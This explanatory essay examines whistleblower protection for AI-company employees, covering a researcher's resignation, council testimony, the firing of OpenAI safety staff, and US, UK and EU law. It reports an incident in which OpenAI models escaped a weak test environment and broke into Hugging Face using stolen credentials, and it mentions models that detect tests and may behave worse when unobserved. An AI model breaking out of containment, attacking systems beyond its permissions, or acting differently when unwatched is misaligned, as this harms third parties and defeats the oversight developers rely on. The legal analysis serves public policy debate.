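The OpenAI whistleblowers' strategy resembled Haugen's. Building AI that might one day be dangerous was not clearly illegal, so they complained to the SEC about agreements that broke its rule against obstructing whistleblowers. OpenAI's private status was not a barrier, because the rule also covers unlisted companies. But the rule exists to protect reports about securities violations. Even a complete victory would not have given the SEC power over unsafe models or staff who could assess them.

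The complaint attracted attention in Congress. On 1 August Grassley (2024), a Republican senator who had campaigned against such agreements for over a decade, wrote to Sam Altman that OpenAI's terms "may be stifling your employees from making protected disclosures". The SEC's response is harder to see from outside. The agency has to review what whistleblowers send it, but it has no deadline and need not open an investigation. In 2021 it would not confirm whether it was looking into Haugen's allegations.

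### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. "Neither company is acting responsibly", he wrote, and both were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that could improve itself. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reported 169 million views five days later.

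Coxon does not appear to have disclosed any documents. Press accounts of his posts, his Axios interview and his later testimony mention none. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He worried about what would come next, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

This seems to conflict with his charge that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly, but the two can be reconciled. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon did not dismiss the companies' safety work as fake. He thought it inadequate for the pressure the companies were under, and he did not think private companies should decide alone whether to build such systems. A company could follow all its own safety rules and still be open to that criticism.

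On 5 October Coxon testified voluntarily before the New York City Council. He considered it "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs", and said that this could end in extinction. He also told the council that AI now writes most of the companies' code and that staff no longer check it very carefully.

Stan (2026) reported in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* that two other former researchers testified under subpoena. Daniel Kokotajlo said that OpenAI took days to discover the Hugging Face breach. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, said he sent its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures to try to stop Google's Pentagon deal. Turner said Google signed the deal while senior policy staff were still reviewing the 25 pages.

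### Agreement from the employer, and the sceptics

Facebook disputed Haugen's reading of its research, whereas Coxon's former colleagues largely agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that "Jacob is correct here". His personal estimate of the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade was more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was doing what it could but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem.

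Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", though paddo noted that he then published a plan to keep building. Within days Altman and Elon Musk had also accepted that development needed to slow, according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). At the hearing, council speaker Julie Menin asked each company's representative to quantify the worst-case risk. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI did not know, and said it did not matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Menin called the answer "flippant at best".

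Sceptics suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt", and some evidence supports him. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He still holds equity in OpenAI, but accusing the company of recklessness is unlikely to raise its value. The sceptics have a better case against the executives who agreed with him, because they still run their companies, two of which were preparing to sell shares to the public.

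Hubinger's reply is strong evidence that senior people at Anthropic sincerely fear extinction, which was one of Coxon's claims. It is much weaker evidence that they are right, because the two men worked at the same company and may have formed their views from the same conversations and research.

Internal documents could confirm or refute some of the testimony. Code review records would show how carefully staff check what AI writes, and OpenAI's security logs would show how long it took to notice the Hugging Face breach. Google could produce Turner's 25 pages and the date it signed. Unpublished safety tests might make Coxon's forecast more or less plausible. He told Mills that models can now detect when people are testing them, and a company's internal results could show how often this happens and whether the models behave worse when they don't detect a test. But researchers could not agree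 on what Facebook's survey showed about girls already using Instagram, and test results from today's models would leave far more room for argument about systems that nobody has built yet.

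## How the law treats a warning about harm that has not happened

Violation-based protection, which Frances Haugen had when she went to the SEC, covers only reports of suspected lawbreaking. Danger-based protection also covers reports of a serious danger, even if no one has broken the law. The signatories of the 2024 letter wrote that ordinary protections "focus on illegal activity". That was true of the law that applied to most of them, but danger-based rules already existed elsewhere.

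### Where danger-based rules already existed

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes a patchwork of state laws, court decisions and federal laws for particular industries. For staff at OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, the most important is section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code. It bars employers from retaliating against someone who tells a government agency or a manager about a suspected violation of federal, state or local law. It does not protect an employee who reports something dangerous but lawful. Nearly all the signatories came from OpenAI, so their complaint about this gap was largely accurate.

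Federal employees have had broader protection for decades. They may report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" even if no one has broken the law. Railway workers may report hazardous safety or security conditions (Bullock and Arnold, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, 2025). Until January 2022, New York protected employees only if they reported a violation that also created a danger, but now either is enough. Illinois also has a danger-based law, although *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) treats New York as the only state exception.

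The word "specific" matters a great deal to anyone warning about the future. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court heard the case of a police chief who had told a newspaper that understaffing put the public at risk. The court said that judges should look at how likely the harm is, how soon it may come and how bad it would be. Employees therefore do not have to wait for an accident before they give a warning. But a prediction about AI in ten years would be weak on likelihood and timing, however terrible the outcome.

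British law also covers likely future danger. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects a worker who discloses information and reasonably believes that it shows someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered", and that disclosing it is in the public interest. In *Kraus v Penson Software*, an appeal tribunal interpreted "likely" in the same part of the act as probable rather than possible. A worker who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% could still argue that a risk of that size endangers people now. Google DeepMind is based in London, so its British staff already had this protection when the letter appeared.

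### A warning before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The attack involved hundreds of AI agents and lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

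Suppose that in June an OpenAI employee had noticed that the test environment was weak, expected a model to break out and attack another company, and told a government body. Sayidali and colleagues use a similar example and find it unclear whether existing law would protect the employee. Protection depends on where the employee works and how they describe the problem.

| Law | What the employee must reasonably believe | Protected? |
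|---|---|---|
| General California law | The company is breaking a law or rule | Not for the danger alone |
| California's SB 53 | There is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or the company is breaking SB 53 | Doubtful for the danger; yes for a breach |
| New York law | There is a violation, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Probably |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | The company has broken federal law, or has failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger | Probably, if Congress had passed it |

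Under general California law, the employee would have to report something the company was already doing wrong, which might have been possible. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment while assuring the public that it kept such tests under strict control. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit singles out one company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified.

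If Bonta is right, OpenAI was breaking the law before any model reached Hugging Face, and an early warning could have counted as a report of a violation. The employee would have needed only reasonable cause to believe there was a violation, not proof. But few engineers in June would have thought of a weak test environment as a public nuisance. Bullock and Arnold foresaw this problem in 2025. They thought an enterprising prosecutor might stretch broad laws to fit such a case after a disaster, but that an employee could not rely on this beforehand.

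SB 53, California's law on frontier AI companies, took effect in January 2026. It protects reports of danger only if the danger comes from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Qualifying incidents include a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control, which is a good description of what happened in July. But an employee who had predicted a break-in at one hosting company would have predicted harm too small to qualify. They would have had a better case if they had argued that a model able to do this could also get into a hospital or a power grid.

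A breach of SB 53 itself would be easier to report. The act requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. If those policies included the published framework, an employee who noticed the failure would have had a violation to report.

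SB 53 can also be criticized for covering too few workers. Its whistleblower protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The bill as first introduced set a higher threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries but covered employees and contractors generally. LawAI thought even that version was "clearly drafted to minimize controversy". An engineer who maintains the test servers might find a security flaw in them before anyone on the safety team does, but SB 53 would not protect the engineer for reporting the danger. General California law fills part of this gap, because any employee may report a breach of state law, including a breach of SB 53.

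An employee who worked in New York would have a more straightforward case under that state's law. They would first have to make a good-faith effort to tell the company, unless an exception applied, such as an imminent and serious danger to the public. A break-in at an AI hosting company might not count as a danger to "public health or safety", since the immediate harm is to computers and data. The proposed federal act also covers dangers to national security, so it would more easily cover a cyberattack. But an employee would have to show that the company had failed to respond properly, which would be difficult if managers did not know about the weakness or were already fixing it.

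All of these laws are most useful to an insider who can point to a specific flaw in a particular model. They would be much less useful to someone in Jacob Coxon's position, who fears that the whole AI race will end in a loss of control. Bullock and Arnold expect that even the federal bill would probably not protect reports about "highly speculative future harms".

### Congress and the European Union

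Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a companion bill in the House.

In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The amendment would also cover contractors. Congress passes the defense bill every year, so Sayidali and colleagues saw the amendment as the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. Senators often offer amendments that never get a vote, however, and neither the original bill nor the amendment had become law by late August 2026. The employee in the example had no such federal protection in June.

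The bill would also have helped people like Daniel Kokotajlo by preventing any contract from waiving an employee's right to report. OpenAI dropped its exit terms voluntarily in 2024, but other companies remained free to write similar ones.

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, including breaches that have not happened but are "very likely to occur". From 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, the EU's AI Act extended this protection to people who report breaches of the act. The act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so an employee in Europe who expects a model to break out may now be able to cite that duty in a warning. It is less clear how far the duty applies to an experimental model that the company has not released.

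The European example suggests that the two forms of protection become more alike as governments regulate AI. Each new safety duty creates another violation that employees can report, so a law that protects reports of violations covers more of their warnings.

### Trade secrets and false alarms

A whistleblower law can also protect too many disclosures. LawAI warns that if it covered every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring someone who knew them. A public description of a dangerous capability might also help criminals or hostile governments reproduce it. Employees can also be mistaken if, for instance, they see one frightening test result and never hear that colleagues have fixed the problem.

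Supporters of the federal bill reply that it protects only reports made to government officials or within the company, so an employee who gave model secrets to a competitor or posted them online would have no defence. The reasonable-belief test excludes wild accusations but still protects an employee who makes an honest mistake. Without that protection, few people would report anything before a disaster had proved them right. A mistaken report to a government office mostly takes up officials' time, without the lasting damage that a mistaken press story can do to a company.

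A law that limits the channels for disclosure deals well with the concern about trade secrets, and Joshua Achiam's objection to the 2024 letter has much less force against it. Some people who are usually wary of AI regulation have also reacted favourably to bills of this kind, including Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the commentator Dean Ball.

Limited reporting channels require a competent official to receive the reports. LawAI recommends a hotline or a designated government office with experience of handling sensitive AI information. Since 2016, federal trade secret law has let people disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law. An employee in New York who reported a danger that broke no law might therefore be protected from dismissal but still be sued over trade secrets in the report.

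### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had asked to examine the attack independently. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

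A week later Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They say they do not believe they ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. The attack was without precedent, they write, and OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation. Korbak tried to follow the rules as they stood. He said separately that OpenAI had told him orally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, and he wrote, "Talking to METR was my job."

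Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, so that people can still follow what the models are doing. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

Wang said OpenAI's stated reason in her case was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but it did not. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox alongside her own. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

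The three also denied leaking information for an article in The Information about designs that could make OpenAI's models harder to monitor, and said the article had undermined their own work. They had heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but OpenAI had never raised it with them. Balesni believed the company had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

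OpenAI rejected this the next day. According to AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), the company said an internal investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had disclosed. It said it did not dismiss people for raising concerns, and praised the researchers' willingness to speak up. The company told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct with several policy violations. It gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack.

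The public evidence doesn't show who is right. The three researchers answered the allegations they knew about, while OpenAI said there was more and kept it private. An employer can have proper reasons for not publishing a personnel investigation, and the researchers have an obvious interest in having their version believed. Korbak's messages to METR, and the rules in force when he sent them, would probably resolve much of his case. For now, as Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

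The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR, but that has not happened. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, although OpenAI can redact confidential information from their reports.

SB 53 might help the three if they sued, since their jobs probably fell within the narrow range it covers and it protects reports made inside a company. They would need to show that they had warned of a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, and that OpenAI dismissed them for it. Their letter describes a commitment to safety but identifies no such warning. Motive is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali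 and colleagues observe that almost no one can prove such a dismissal was retaliation.

### Telling an independent expert

Korbak spoke to METR on OpenAI's behalf, not as a whistleblower, so he needed no whistleblower protection as long as he stayed within his instructions. None of the four American laws in the example would have protected disclosures that went beyond those instructions, because METR is neither a government body nor part of OpenAI.

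The 2024 letter asked for this kind of channel, to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. California's two laws and New York's protect reports to public authorities and within the company. The federal bill would do the same, and Bullock and Arnold note that it would not cover disclosures to the media or watchdog groups. The EU directive protects reports to the employer and to public authorities and, in limited circumstances, disclosures to the public. A private report to an evaluator does not fit any of these categories.

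British law is more flexible and can protect a disclosure to almost anyone if the worker reasonably believes the information is substantially true, is not seeking personal gain and acts reasonably. The worker must also meet a condition such as having already told the employer or having reason to fear retaliation. A tribunal considers who received the information, so a disclosure to a specialist evaluator bound to secrecy would probably be easier to justify than one to a newspaper.

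American federal employees have even more freedom. They may report a danger to anyone, including the press, unless a law or an executive order makes the information secret. The federal AI bill uses the same "substantial and specific danger" standard but lets workers report to far fewer people because of concerns about trade secrets. Lawmakers could still let workers report to a trusted evaluator by naming suitable organisations and requiring them to keep what they receive confidential. In Britain, ministers can already add to an official list of bodies to which workers may report.
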